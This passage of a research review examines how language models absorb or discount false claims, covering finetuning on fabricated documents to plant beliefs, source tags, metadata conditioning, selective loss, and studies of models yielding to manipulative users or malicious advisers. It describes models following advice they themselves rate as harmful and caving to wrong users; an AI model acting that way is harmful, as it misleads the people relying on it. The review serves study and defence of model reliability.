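Models don't learn to treat every claim they train on as true. They train on stories that describe Hogwarts as a school in Scotland, but when Sutradhar and Roger asked the original Qwen3-8B whether famous fictional things such as Hogwarts and Darth Vader were real, it gave "real" an average probability of 0.002.

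The likely reason is that the original training data contain much more than the novels. Reviews, encyclopaedia entries and interviews with the author describe Hogwarts from outside the story, and a model has to treat the school as fictional to predict them well. Texts about real Scottish schools don't mention Hogwarts. The finetuning sets lacked this contrast, which appears in the original data in thousands of different forms rather than as one sentence repeated at the top of every page. This explanation is an inference from how training works, since nobody can easily remove all the commentary on a famous novel and retrain a large model to test it.

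Finetuning on a single false fact barely changed this knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger averaged results from 25 such models, each trained on 10,000 documents, and the probability of "real" for famous fiction rose only to 0.063. For invented names the models had never seen, such as the Ondari River, it rose from 0.008 to 0.343. Most of these names had nothing to do with the finetuning documents, so the models seem to have become more likely to treat unfamiliar things in general as real. This is worse than treating famous fiction as real, because a newly invented disease is unfamiliar and has no critics yet.

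A disclaimer might work better if it resembled the way people usually mark fiction. In an informal 2026 experiment, someone finetuned a model on documents with various introductions and reported that a flat denial did little to reduce the model's belief, while naming a known fiction author or quoting a credible expert's denial reduced it considerably. The idea is reasonable, but the evidence is slight. The experiment used only one false claim, and when a reader objected, the experimenter agreed that the effect came largely from differences in phrasing and from the model learning to disbelieve that particular claim. Any mention of athletics or medals, the subject of the claim, made a large difference.

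Synthetic document finetuning is also an extreme case of training. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, half of the finetuning data, about 20 million tokens, supported a single claim, whereas the original training of a large model covers trillions of tokens on many subjects. The documents also resemble one another. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in its documents. The finetuning comes after the developer has turned the model into an assistant, and finetuning at this stage does some damage. One of Højmark and Scheurer's models trailed off into random text in 2% to 10% of its replies, and scores on general tests fell.

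Slocum and colleagues found that models typically came to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but the bixonimania hoax consisted of only two preprints and a couple of blog posts. Their results are therefore no evidence that a model would come to believe the disease is real from those few pages. They apply better to a falsehood that thousands of pages repeat. If the claim was plausible and nothing else in the training data contradicted it, a disclaimer on every page would probably do little to stop a model from believing it.

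## Can training change which sources a model absorbs?

Finetuning can make a language model absorb more from one source than from another, even when the new texts give no other sign of which source is better. Researchers have shown this using random strings as sources, but the difference was small. Other methods label a text's source, stop the model from imitating flagged passages, or change the text before training. Most of the evidence for these other methods comes from useless or offensive material, so it may not apply to a paper described as made up in its own text.

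### One reliable tag and one unreliable tag

The first clear demonstration came from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, which first circulated in 2023. They finetuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about 4,000 famous people. Each person had a random string as an alias. A definition linked the alias to the person's name, and it began with a tag, another random string, which stood for the definition's source. In this illustration "qwerty" is the reliable tag and "poiuyt" the unreliable one:

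| Stage | Definition | Questions in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| First | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen |
| First | poiuyt abc Socrates | Where did abc live? The UK |
| Second | qwerty bgn Darwin | None |
| Second | poiuyt qwe Curie | None |

In the first stage, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra, while the answers about abc were never true of Socrates. The questions covered each person's sex, dates of birth and death, region, occupation and nationality. Definitions and questions appeared in separate documents, so the model could connect them only through its weights.

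The second stage used new people and new aliases but no questions, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was right. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. A model that had absorbed the last definition in the table would answer that qwe was a scientist.

The model's answers fitted the definition more often when the definition carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the difference small but significant. It held up over 20 runs with different random strings, and it was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition with almost identical losses, but it used the ones tagged reliable more when answering questions. Slocum and colleagues' disclaimers mostly failed to produce this separation between learning to predict a text and using it to answer questions.

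The researchers call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because it arose from ordinary finetuning that was not designed to produce it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) credits Berglund and colleagues (2023) with a similar finding and interprets both as inference to the best explanation, since the first source being reliable would explain why the answers keep matching its definitions.

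In this experiment, "reliable" means only that the text marked with a tag agreed with the rest of the training data. A popular conspiracy theory can also agree with much of the training data, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that this could poison a model. By the same standard, a truthful source that contradicts a common misunderstanding would look unreliable.

The experiment also can't show whether a model discounts claims with the unreliable tag or believes the opposite. Those claims were always false, so the best response was to conclude that qwe is *not* Curie. But ruling out one person among thousands barely narrows down who qwe is, so a model that believed the opposite would answer about the same as one that ignored the claim. Telling them apart would require claims with only two possible answers.

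### What the effect depends on

When each tag was right half the time, the tags made no difference to what the model absorbed. As the tags became more informative, the gap between them grew. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5%, the model absorbed the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones. It had trained on several answers about each of those people, and the answers showed which definitions were wrong. So the model gave the source's reputation more weight than direct evidence about the claim, which is too much trust even in a good source.

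The effect also depended on word order and was clear when the name came last, as in the table. When the tag came last, after the alias and the name, the effect disappeared on direct questions about the name and was weaker on others. A tag can't influence the prediction of a name that comes before it, and a late confession like the one in the first bixonimania preprint has the same weakness. The effect mostly disappeared when the alias came after the name, because models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

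Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion weights and grew with size. This may have more to do with general knowledge than with learning about sources, since a model has to know that Socrates didn't live in the UK to notice that a definition is wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a weak version of the effect in a much smaller model that they trained from scratch on an artificial number task requiring no such knowledge. They also found the effect in Llama 2 7B, in the larger GPT-Neo models, and in a program that classifies images of digits. They count T5-3B, a model with a different design, as another replication, but in their appendix, two-stage training seemed to have no effect on one of the two datasets.

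On direct questions about names, the model did better with definitions that carried a third tag, which it had not seen in the first stage, than with those that carried the reliable tag. The researchers say they are unsure how to explain this. When they trained the model on both stages together, it did better with the reliable tag.

If the result is real, the first stage made the model learn less from both familiar tags, and least from the unreliable one. That would be discernment mixed with some blanket doubt. The first stage may instead have taught a narrow habit. Its questions never asked for a name, so the model may have learned to use definitions with a familiar tag only for questions about nationalities and occupations. That habit would not have applied to definitions with an unfamiliar tag. Either way, a developer who wants a model to trust good sources should compare them with unknown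 sources as well as bad ones.

### How could a model learn this?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two mechanisms, which could both be at work. The first concerns gradients. A text's gradient describes how small changes in each weight would alter the model's loss on that text, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Let *g*(definition) and *g*(question) be the gradients for a definition and for a question about the same alias. After one small training step of size η on the definition, the loss on the question changes by about

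−η × *g*(definition) · *g*(question)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in roughly the same direction. In that case, learning the definition also helps the model answer the question. If the inner product is zero, the model can learn to recite the definition without getting better at answering the question.

Between the first and second stages, the researchers measured these gradients for the new definitions. Definitions with the reliable tag had gradients that were better aligned with those of their questions. But by the formula above, better alignment is nearly the same thing as the effect itself, measured one step at a time. The result describes the model after the first stage but doesn't explain how ordinary training produced that alignment.

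The suggested reason is that training on small batches of text favours weights for which different batches have similar gradients. Larger batches should weaken this tendency, and the effect did shrink as batches grew, nearly disappearing when each training step used all the data. But performance on everything else fell too, so the test is inconclusive.

The other mechanism is selective retrieval. A model might store definitions with different tags in slightly different ways, then learn in the first stage to draw mainly on the reliable ones when answering. New definitions with the reliable tag would be stored the same way, so the model would use them more.

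To test this, the researchers trained probes to identify which tag an alias's definition had carried, using the model's internal activations while it answered a question about that alias. The probes failed with the standard word order but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. So the model probably doesn't retrieve the tag and use it to determine whether to rely on the definition. It may still draw mainly on where it stored the reliable definitions, without representing anything about the others.

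This matters for epistemic vigilance because such a model could hardly explain its doubts. If asked why it had ignored a claim, its answer might not reflect where the claim came from.

### Why did credible institutions make no difference?

If models learn to favour reliable sources, their original training should have taught them to prefer claims from well-known institutions. Slocum and colleagues tested this with the rewritten documents described in the previous section and found that it made no difference whether the institutions were famous, invented or absent.

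They found something similar when they improved a set of poor documents, which contradicted the false world in places and contained leftovers such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent and more direct in stating the claim strengthened belief substantially, while making them more realistic had much less effect. A placeholder where an author's name should be is a fairly good clue that a text is fabricated, but such clues seem to have done little to stop the model from believing the claim.

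These findings don't refute implicit meta-learning, because the two experiments differ in several ways. In Krasheninnikov's first stage, a tag at the start of each definition predicted perfectly whether the definition was right. A university's name predicts accuracy much less reliably, because real universities appear in hoaxes and a believable invented university looks like a real one missing from the model's training data. Names also appear mid-document, sometimes after the claim.

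The number of documents could matter as well. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim, and a weaker source may catch up if it repeats itself often enough. Suppose a model starts with 1% belief in a claim. Each document from a strong source adds 0.002 to the log-odds, and each document from a weak source adds half as much:

| Number of documents | Belief, strong source | Belief, weak source |
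|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | more than 0.99 | more than 0.99 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a twofold difference between sources could be invisible at the end of a long finetuning run.

One experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would invent two institutions and finetune a model on documents from both, along with other texts that confirm one institution's claims and contradict the other's. They would then use between 100 and 40,000 documents to implant new false facts, attributed to either institution or to a third, unfamiliar one. For a second model, they would skip the first step and attribute the false facts to famous institutions.

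If the gap between institutions appeared with few documents and closed with many, repetition would explain it. If the gap appeared only after the first step, original training must not teach models much about institutions. If there were no gap even then, implicit meta-learning may work with three-word definitions but not with ordinary prose. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list toy datasets as a limitation. To test self-undermining texts, researchers could replace the institutions with confessions, worded differently each time because a model that has learned to discount one fixed sentence may not recognise another.

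### Labelling the source during pretraining

Pretraining is a model's initial training on a huge collection of text. Developers usually know which website each page came from, and several groups have tried putting that information at the start of the page.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. One eighth of the text described people whose facts appeared 100 times in training. The rest was "junk", biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never came up in the text. The junk cut the useful knowledge the model stored, relative to its size, by a factor of up to 20. When every useful biography began with a special token, whose meaning was never explained to the model, the loss was only about twofold.

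The junk in this experiment was no less accurate than the useful text, but it was rarely repeated, so the model learned to concentrate on text whose facts come up again. That is a poor defence against popular falsehoods, because a hoax copied by a thousand websites would count as useful. Measuring usefulness by repetition would also count a correct paper as junk if nobody cited it.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, applied the idea to real web pages. For the first 90% of training, the name of the website preceded each page, and the loss covered only the page itself. For the last 10% they left the names out, because a model that had always seen them did badly without them. They compared models with 1.6 billion weights on ten standard tests:

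| Training | Average score | Score on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 160 billion tokens | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| Standard, 240 billion tokens | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| Filtered for quality, 160 billion tokens | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| With website names, 160 billion tokens | 56.7 | 38.5 |

The labelled model matched one trained on 50% more text. Of the ten benchmarks, TruthfulQA is the most relevant to absorbing falsehoods, because it tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Labels improved the TruthfulQA score only slightly more than filtering or extra text did, and each result comes from a single training run.

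Labels also gave users some control over the finished model. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia website and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model had learned to associate different sites with different kinds of answer, but this doesn't show that it believed 4chan less, because a good imitator of 4chan would also do worse on the test. Most users also never put a website's name in front of their question, so they wouldn't use this control.

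Random strings worked just as well as the websites' names, so the model didn't need to know a site's reputation in advance. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may learn to give priority to useful sites, as in implicit meta-learning. They also suggest that it may instead organise its knowledge better when it can tell which pages belong together, without learning which sites are good. To find out, one could train a model on two sites, one of which is more accurate, then on pages where the two contradict each other about unrelated, invented facts, and then ask about those facts without naming either site.

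Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to show that models trained with labels are worse than models trained without them at working out what kind of text they are reading when the prompt is short, though they do better when it is longer. A model that relies on labels might therefore be slower to notice from a few lines that an unlabelled text is a hoax, although the study didn't test this. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) warns in its subtitle that reliable labels can "silently control" a model's behaviour.

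In 2025, Ahdritz and Kleiman described models trained with such labels as small proofs of concept, and expected more capable ones to judge sources better. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a large open model, was pretrained on texts preceded by labels giving their type, language, subject and source. Its developers say this makes learning more efficient. The obvious next step is to run full-sized models trained this way through tests such as Ahdritz and Kleiman's.

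### Teaching a model where it learned something

A model that could remember where it read a claim could judge the source when someone asks. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to teach TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, to remember its sources. They inserted an identifier into the text of each of 100,000 artificial documents. Then they used half the documents to finetune the model to answer questions and cite the right document, and tested it on the other half.

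When the identifier appeared after every sentence, the model answered 89% of questions correctly and cited the right document first for 47% of those answers, so it got both right about 42% of the time. Citations were poor when the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document. But a single identifier at the end worked reasonably well if the model first recited the rest of the document, which makes each answer longer.

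The documents didn't contradict one another and none was unreliable, so the experiment measured memory for sources, not distrust. Wrong citations would be a serious problem for a vigilant model, because it might attribute a claim from a bixonimania preprint to a sound paper about conjunctivitis and distrust the wrong source. Accurate recall wouldn't be enough, since several models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments could identify which observer had the better record but didn't use that information.

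When the identifier came at the start of a document, the model also answered fewer questions correctly. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that its recall had come to depend on seeing the identifier first, which the questions didn't supply. This is a defect for honest documents but useful for hoaxes, because a developer would want a hoax's claims to stay tied to the label and not come up without it. Slocum and colleagues also put their disclaimers at the start, but these mostly failed to have this effect. The reason may be that their documents all repeated the same claim, whereas each of Khalifa's facts appeared in only one document (in several shuffled copies). Checking this would require testing unique identifiers and shared disclaimers on the same facts.

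### Reading without imitating

Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting every word of a text, including the false ones. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, removed that reward for selected passages. Their loss, in its simplest form, is

−Σ *wᵢ* log *p*(*xᵢ* | everything before *xᵢ*)

where *wᵢ* is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. The flagged words stay in view, so the model can use them to predict what follows, but it gets no credit for predicting the flagged words themselves.

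They tested this on insults and other toxic comments from Reddit, which they mixed into the last four billion tokens of training for OLMo 1B, a small open model. The model trained with their method wrote less toxic text and recognised toxicity better than one trained in the ordinary way on the same comments. A model that saw only the harmless sentences from those comments recognised toxicity no better than one that had seen none of them.

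In a second experiment, they finetuned the model on facts about invented authors and flagged only the authors' names. The resulting model used a name in 4% of its answers, compared with 34% after ordinary finetuning. It answered 21% of questions fully correctly, compared with 28% after ordinary finetuning and 3.5% without any finetuning.

This is weak evidence about disbelief, because the facts about the authors were not flagged and the model was supposed to learn them. It does show how the method could fail on a hoax. If a developer flagged only the word "bixonimania", the model could still learn that blue light causes the condition and merely avoid the name. The developer would have to flag the claims and every later sentence that relies on them.

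Used carefully, though, selective loss suits self-undermining texts fairly well. A developer could flag the claims in the first preprint and leave the confessions unflagged. The model would then not be trained to predict that the disease exists, but it would still be trained to predict "this entire paper is made up" after reading the claims. That might teach it what a fabricated paper looks like. A person or program would first have to find the claims.

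Wang and colleagues also tried a harsher version, which penalises the model for giving flagged words a high probability. For false claims, that would be closer to inversion than to discounting, because it would push the model away from everything a fraudulent paper says, including the parts that are true. The harsher version also made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit comments, while the simpler one did not, so some of the penalty spread beyond the flagged words to other text from the same source.

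### Rewriting and filtering

A developer who already knows that a text is false can change it before training. She could rewrite "Cakes bake at 450°F" as "Cakes bake at 350°F, not 450°F" instead of putting a disclaimer above it. Training would then reward the model for predicting the true temperature, and the denial would stay attached to the false claim.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a small test in which the denial was part of the sentence. They skipped the first stage and finetuned a model only on new definitions, with "is" and "is not" in place of the tags. The model gave the name from the definition more often when the definition used "is" and the question asked directly who the alias was. Definitions with "is" had no such advantage on questions about attributes such as the person's country.

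So the denial worked on one test but not the other. This may be a hard case, because "qwe is not Curie" gives no alternative to believe. People have the same trouble with the twyrin who isn't a doctor. A rewritten sentence that supplies the correct temperature might work better, just as corrections work better on people when the corrections include another explanation. Rewriting also suits a claim shown to be false better than one that has only lost its support. If a trial of real eye drops turns out to be fraudulent, an accurate rewrite would state that the trial provides no evidence, not that the drops don't work.

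The remaining option is to leave the text out. Developers already filter pretraining data, but mostly for general quality. The filter that Gao and colleagues used for comparison kept the best-scoring 70% of a large collection of web pages. It raised the average score by only 0.3 points, though the collection had already been through the same filter. A quality filter could easily let through a hoax that looks like a research paper.

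*TRACE* (2025) comes closer to a filter for reliability. Its developers finetuned a model with about a billion weights to score articles from 0.1 to 1.0, with instructions to consider accuracy, transparent evidence and whether a text contradicts itself. They tested it on websites that were not in its training data, so it couldn't just memorise which sites were good. But it reads only the first 2,240 tokens of its input, or under 2,000 words of English, so it would miss a confession near the end of a long paper.

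Filtering has two further drawbacks. If hoaxes are like insults, a model that never sees a hoax in training may be worse at recognising one that a user pastes into a chat. Removing a source also doesn't remove its influence on other texts. A filter that removed every paper labelled as fake in its own text would have caught both bixonimania preprints but missed the article in *Cureus*, which repeated the claim without the admissions.

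## Can a model be trained to doubt bad sources without doubting good ones?

Training can make a language model better at telling good advice from bad, provided it rewards the model for accepting good advice as well as rejecting bad advice. Rewarding only rejection mostly produces blanket doubt. The evidence comes largely from small models answering trivia and exam questions, and none of it involves papers containing an admission that they were made up.

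### Sensitivity and criterion

To measure discernment, we need to know at least how often a model accepts good claims and how often it accepts bad ones. Signal detection theory converts these rates into two more useful measures, sensitivity and the criterion. It assumes that each claim produces some degree of conviction in the reader, and that the reader accepts every claim above some threshold. Conviction follows a bell curve for good claims and another for bad ones, with a higher average for good claims. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the averages.

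If *H* is the share of good claims that the reader accepts and *F* the share of bad ones, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that *z*(0.50) = 0, *z*(0.84) = 1 and *z*(0.16) = −1. Three imaginary readers show how the numbers work:

| Reader | Good claims accepted | Bad claims accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
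| Even-handed | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 50% | 2% | 2 | +1 |
| Trusting | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 |

All three tell the claims apart equally well. *d′* measures discernment, and blanket doubt is a rise in *c* with no rise in *d′*.

The best criterion depends on how common bad sources are and how much each kind of mistake costs:

best *c* = ln [(share bad × cost of believing a bad claim) / (share good × cost of rejecting a good one)] / *d′*

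If half of all sources are bad and both mistakes are equally harmful, the best criterion *c* is 0. If only one source in a hundred is bad, a reader with a *d′* of 2 should set *c* at about −2.3, which means accepting nearly every good claim and 90% of the bad ones. A stricter reader would reject more additional good claims than bad ones. If believing a falsehood is 99 times as harmful as rejecting a truth, as it may be in medicine, the best *c* is 0 even then. Because the best criterion depends on how common bad sources are, a model that practises on mostly bad ones will learn a criterion that is too strict for ordinary reading.

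### When users correct and when they manipulate

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, applied this theory to seven language models. They asked each model exam questions several times and kept the questions it answered consistently. A scripted user then pushed a wrong answer if the model had been right, or the right answer if it had been wrong. So *H* is how often the model gave way when the user was right, and *F* is how often it gave way when the user was wrong.

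| Model and situation | Gave way, user right | Gave way, user wrong | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B, user only asks it to double-check | 39% | 11% | 0.91 | +0.74 |
| Ministral 3 14B, user keeps repeating an answer | 92% | 69% | 0.87 | −0.93 |
| GPT-6 Luna, user claims expertise | 61% | 7% | 1.75 | +0.60 |
| The same, with an instruction to demand evidence | 32% | 1% | 1.86 | +1.40 |
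| DeepSeek-V3.2, user simply disagrees | 79% | 55% | 0.68 | −0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, user cites a textbook | 93% | 97% | −0.45 | −1.66 |

When a user insisted, Ministral became far more likely to change its answer, but not much better or worse at telling when it should. The comparison is a little uneven, because in the first row nobody proposed an answer and the model could only change its answer on its own. The two GPT-6 Luna rows are easier to compare, since only the instruction differs. The instruction told the model to treat claims of expertise as a reason to re-check its answer, and to change it only if an argument held up. With this instruction, the model almost stopped giving in to users who were wrong, but it also corrected only half as many errors. Prompts that told models to check statistics had a similar side effect in Pradhan and Goley's experiment.

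The textbook results bear most directly on sources. When the user was right, they cited a real standard textbook, and when the user was wrong, they cited one that Basta and colleagues had invented. A model that could spot the invented titles could have used them to tell who was right. But four of the seven models were worse at telling correct users from incorrect ones than when the user simply disagreed, and the two GPT-6 models did about as well as before. An invented textbook is similar to Asteria Horizon University, so this result is discouraging for impossible affiliations. It isn't decisive, because the user never said what the book contained.

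In a second experiment, the models acted as customer-support agents and were allowed to change an account's email address only if the system reported that the customer had passed verification. Five models never changed the address without verification in 960 conversations each, and they changed it for at least 98% of verified customers. One of the five was Llama 3.3 70B, which had given in to users in at least 96% of arguments about exam answers, whether the user was right or wrong. So a model that shows almost no discernment in one task can be nearly perfect in another that provides a trustworthy signal and a rule for using it.

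All of this concerns pressure from users, which differs from the influence of documents because developers train models to please users, and a user can repeat herself until the model gives in. The sensitivity estimates also compare questions the model got right with different questions it got wrong, and it may hold its right answers more firmly. The study is therefore more useful for its method than for what its scores imply about how models read documents.

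### Labels from outside

If models do well with a trustworthy signal, developers could attach one to every document. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) finetuned models to use credibility labels. They started with existing sets of questions and retrieved documents. A search program rated how well each document or sentence matched the question, and they converted the ratings into labels of high, medium or low credibility. GPT-3.5, which was given the right answers, then wrote explanations that referred to the labels. The models learned to produce these explanations from about 15,000 examples.

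One of the tests used 480 news-quiz questions, each with one real article and several that language models had written to support a wrong answer. These are the scores when three-quarters of the articles were fake:

| Model | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no labels | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B, labels in the prompt | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B, finetuned to use labels | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 7B, labels in the prompt | 0.21 |
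| Llama 2 7B, finetuned on similar data without labels, then given them | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 7B, finetuned to use labels | 0.44 |

The Llama rows include a control, ordinary finetuning on similar questions, that the impressive-looking Mistral figures lack. That finetuning produced most of Llama's gain on this test, and learning to use labels added only 0.06. Label training made a much larger difference on other tests, which contained irrelevant rather than false documents.

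In training, the labels indicated relevance, but in the news test they also reflected whether an article was real. The skill carried over, which is encouraging, but it required little judgement because the model had learned to rely on anything with a high label, and every fake article had a low one. The model would presumably have relied on a hoax with a high label too.

Pan and colleagues argue against deleting documents with low credibility labels, because labels are sometimes wrong and deletion could lose useful documents. Their finetuned model, which kept every document, did better than other models that discarded the doubtful ones. The argument is sound, but the comparison varies both the model and the policy. They should have tested both policies on the same finetuned model.

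Someone or something still has to produce the labels. *CrEst* (2025) describes a system that estimates each document's credibility without human labelling. It either writes the score into the language model's prompt or uses it to adjust how much attention the model pays to each document. This may be a reasonable way to build a product, but it leaves the judgement of sources to another program, and the language model doesn't learn to recognise bad ones.

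### Resisting and accepting persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to judge when to resist persuasion and when to accept it. They had two small models argue about trivia questions. At each turn, a model produced several replies under different instructions, for example to persuade by logic or by emotion, or to be stubborn or agreeable. Each reply started a new branch of the conversation, so every argument formed a tree.

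The researchers then scored each reply:

score = (1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0) + the scores of all the replies to it

A reply that says only "I disagree" can earn a high score if it leads the conversation to the right answer. Whenever two replies to the same message had different scores, training made the higher-scoring reply more probable relative to the other. In some pairs the higher-scoring reply resisted a wrong argument, and in others it accepted a correct one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained separate models on the first kind of pair, the second kind, and an equal mixture of both.

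They tested the models on arguments in which half the time the other speaker was right. The last two columns here apply the formulas above to their averages, treating every lost right answer as a surrender:

| Model and training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, none | 25% | 66% | −0.26 | −0.53 |
| Mistral 7B, resist only | 65% | 22% | −0.38 | +0.57 |
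| Mistral 7B, both | 53% | 59% | +0.31 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, none | 55% | 62% | +0.41 | −0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, resist only | 51% | 14% | −1.08 | +0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, both | 80% | 69% | +1.34 | +0.18 |

Training Mistral only to resist moved its criterion by more than a standard deviation but did not improve its sensitivity, which is clear evidence of trained blanket doubt. The mixture raised sensitivity in both models and in a third, Llama 3.1 8B. The −1.08 for Llama 70B exaggerates the damage, because in some training runs that model stopped answering questions altogether, and the calculation counts a refusal as giving way.

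In a separate test of the same models, every argument was misinformation. The untrained Llama 70B accepted the false claim 61% of the time, compared with 23% for the model trained on both kinds and 15% for the model trained only to resist. Judged by this test alone, the model trained only to resist would look best, even though it accepts just one good correction in seven.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues correctly predicted whether the 8B version of the balanced model would change its answer in 96% of cases, using only the probabilities the model gave to its original answer and to the other speaker's. How confident the speaker sounded made no significant difference. So the training improved content vigilance, by teaching the model to compare how plausible the answers were. This helps with trivia, which the model partly knows. It would help much less with a new disease, where a false claim can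 be plausible and only the source gives reason to doubt it.

The benefit extended beyond trivia. When the 8B and 70B models debated common-sense questions, their average accuracy differed by 5.3 points depending on which model spoke first. After the 70B model was trained on trivia arguments, the difference was 0.8 points.

### Learning whom to trust

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models in source vigilance, using a set-up much like the naming experiments with preschool children. A model saw five earlier questions and how each of several peers had answered them. Nobody told it which answers were right, so it had to judge them by its own knowledge, as a child does when someone calls a spoon a duck. It then had to answer a new question after seeing the same peers' answers to it.

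The researchers trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a question several times and the training makes its better-scoring attempts more probable. At first they rewarded only right answers. One peer was always right and the other always wrong, so a model could have earned full marks by following the peer with the good record. A small Qwen model reached 86.5% on mathematics problems when it could read the peers' reasoning. But when the researchers swapped the peers' roles for the final question, it still scored 81.1%. It had learned to pick whichever argument looked better, since a model that trusted the peer with the good record would have adopted that peer's wrong answers much more often.

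When both peers were wrong, the model's accuracy fell to 48.7%, below the 64.9% of a similar model that trained and answered alone. Rewarding right answers had therefore taught the model to rely on its peers but not to take their track records into account.

Zhou and colleagues fixed this by splitting the task into two stages. In the first, the model saw only the record and had to name the most reliable peer, earning a reward of 1 for the right name and 0 otherwise. In the second, it saw its own summary, the new question and the new answers, and was rewarded for answering correctly. When the model could see only the peers' final answers, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 73.0% with the original method to 81.1%. Adding the reward for naming a peer without splitting the task lowered accuracy to 62.2%, because the model used the new answers to guess which peer it was supposed to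 name.

The main experiments used harder questions and four peers, three of whom argued for wrong answers. These are the results on 90 general-knowledge questions when the models saw the peers' answers but not their reasoning:

| Method | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| New answers only, with training | 70% | 71% |
| Two stages, no training | 84% | 70% |
| Two stages, with training | 82% | 83% |

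The two-stage procedure was enough for the smaller model, which gained nothing from training, but the larger model needed the training. A model can't track which peers were right on questions it can't answer itself, and both models did worse on a set of 40 graduate-level science questions. The trained 4B model named the reliable peer only 53% of the time on that set, compared with 25% for guessing.

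Trusting a source for its good record can also mislead a model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which used the two stages without any training, scored 97.5% on the science questions. When every peer was wrong on the final question, including the one with the perfect record, it scored 35%, compared with 72.5% when it hadn't seen the records. Asking it to work out its own answer first raised the 35% to 55%. Much of this loss is reasonable, since any sensible person could be misled by a friend who had always been right before. But good sources sometimes repeat bad ones, as *Cureus* did with bixonimania, so a trained model needs to keep checking content after it has decided which sources to trust.

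These experiments largely don't test whether a model can doubt bad sources without doubting good ones. Every panel had exactly one reliable peer out of four, so a model could do well by assuming that most sources are bad. To find out whether the training also makes models distrust good sources, the researchers would need panels with three or four reliable peers. In the main test, the peers were also either always right or always wrong, a difference that even three-year-olds can detect.

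### Acting on a judgement the model already has

Some models judge a source correctly and then answer as if they hadn't, as several did with the observers' records in Zhang, Jiang and Lu's scenarios. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in models that carry out tasks, and reduced it without training. Six recent models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best of four online listings without falling for a scam, or pick the one safe change to a piece of software. GPT-5, which had the right answer, advised them either honestly or maliciously.

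Without advice, the models succeeded 71% of the time. Honest advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it to 31%. The models often followed malicious advice that they could recognize as bad. When asked to rate the recommended action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), they gave malicious recommendations an average of −0.47 and honest ones +0.54.

Robinson and colleagues built what they call a vigilance harness, a program that consults the same model in three separate conversations:

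1. The model reads the advice and extracts the action it recommends.
2. The model rates that action without seeing the adviser's argument. Call the rating *v*.
3. The model chooses an action of its own, without knowing about the advice.

The program keeps an estimate of the adviser's usefulness, λ, which starts at 0.5. After each rating it calculates how probable it is that the adviser is helpful,

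*P* = (1 + *v*)λ / [(1 + *v*)λ + (1 − *v*)(1 − λ)]

and moves λ part of the way there, by 0.5 × |*v*| × (*P* − λ). If the recommended action and the model's own choice differ, the program follows the adviser only when λ exceeds a fixed number τ, which represents the model's own competence.

With the harness, success under malicious advice rose from 31% to 67%, but success under honest advice fell from 91% to 74%. This reduced the gain from honest advice from 20 percentage points to 3. A simple warning that the advice might be manipulative was less effective than the harness against malicious advice, with 49% success, and about the same with honest advice, at 76%.

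The loss on good advice seems to come mostly from the choice of τ, which acts as the criterion. In tasks with a single decision, the formulas reduce to λ = 0.5 + *v*|*v*|/4, so λ can only end up between 0.25 and 0.75. Robinson and colleagues set τ to the model's usual success rate, around 0.7. The program then follows the adviser only if the model rates the action above roughly 0.9. They also report what happened with other values, here for the software task:

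| Setting | Success, malicious advice | Success, honest advice |
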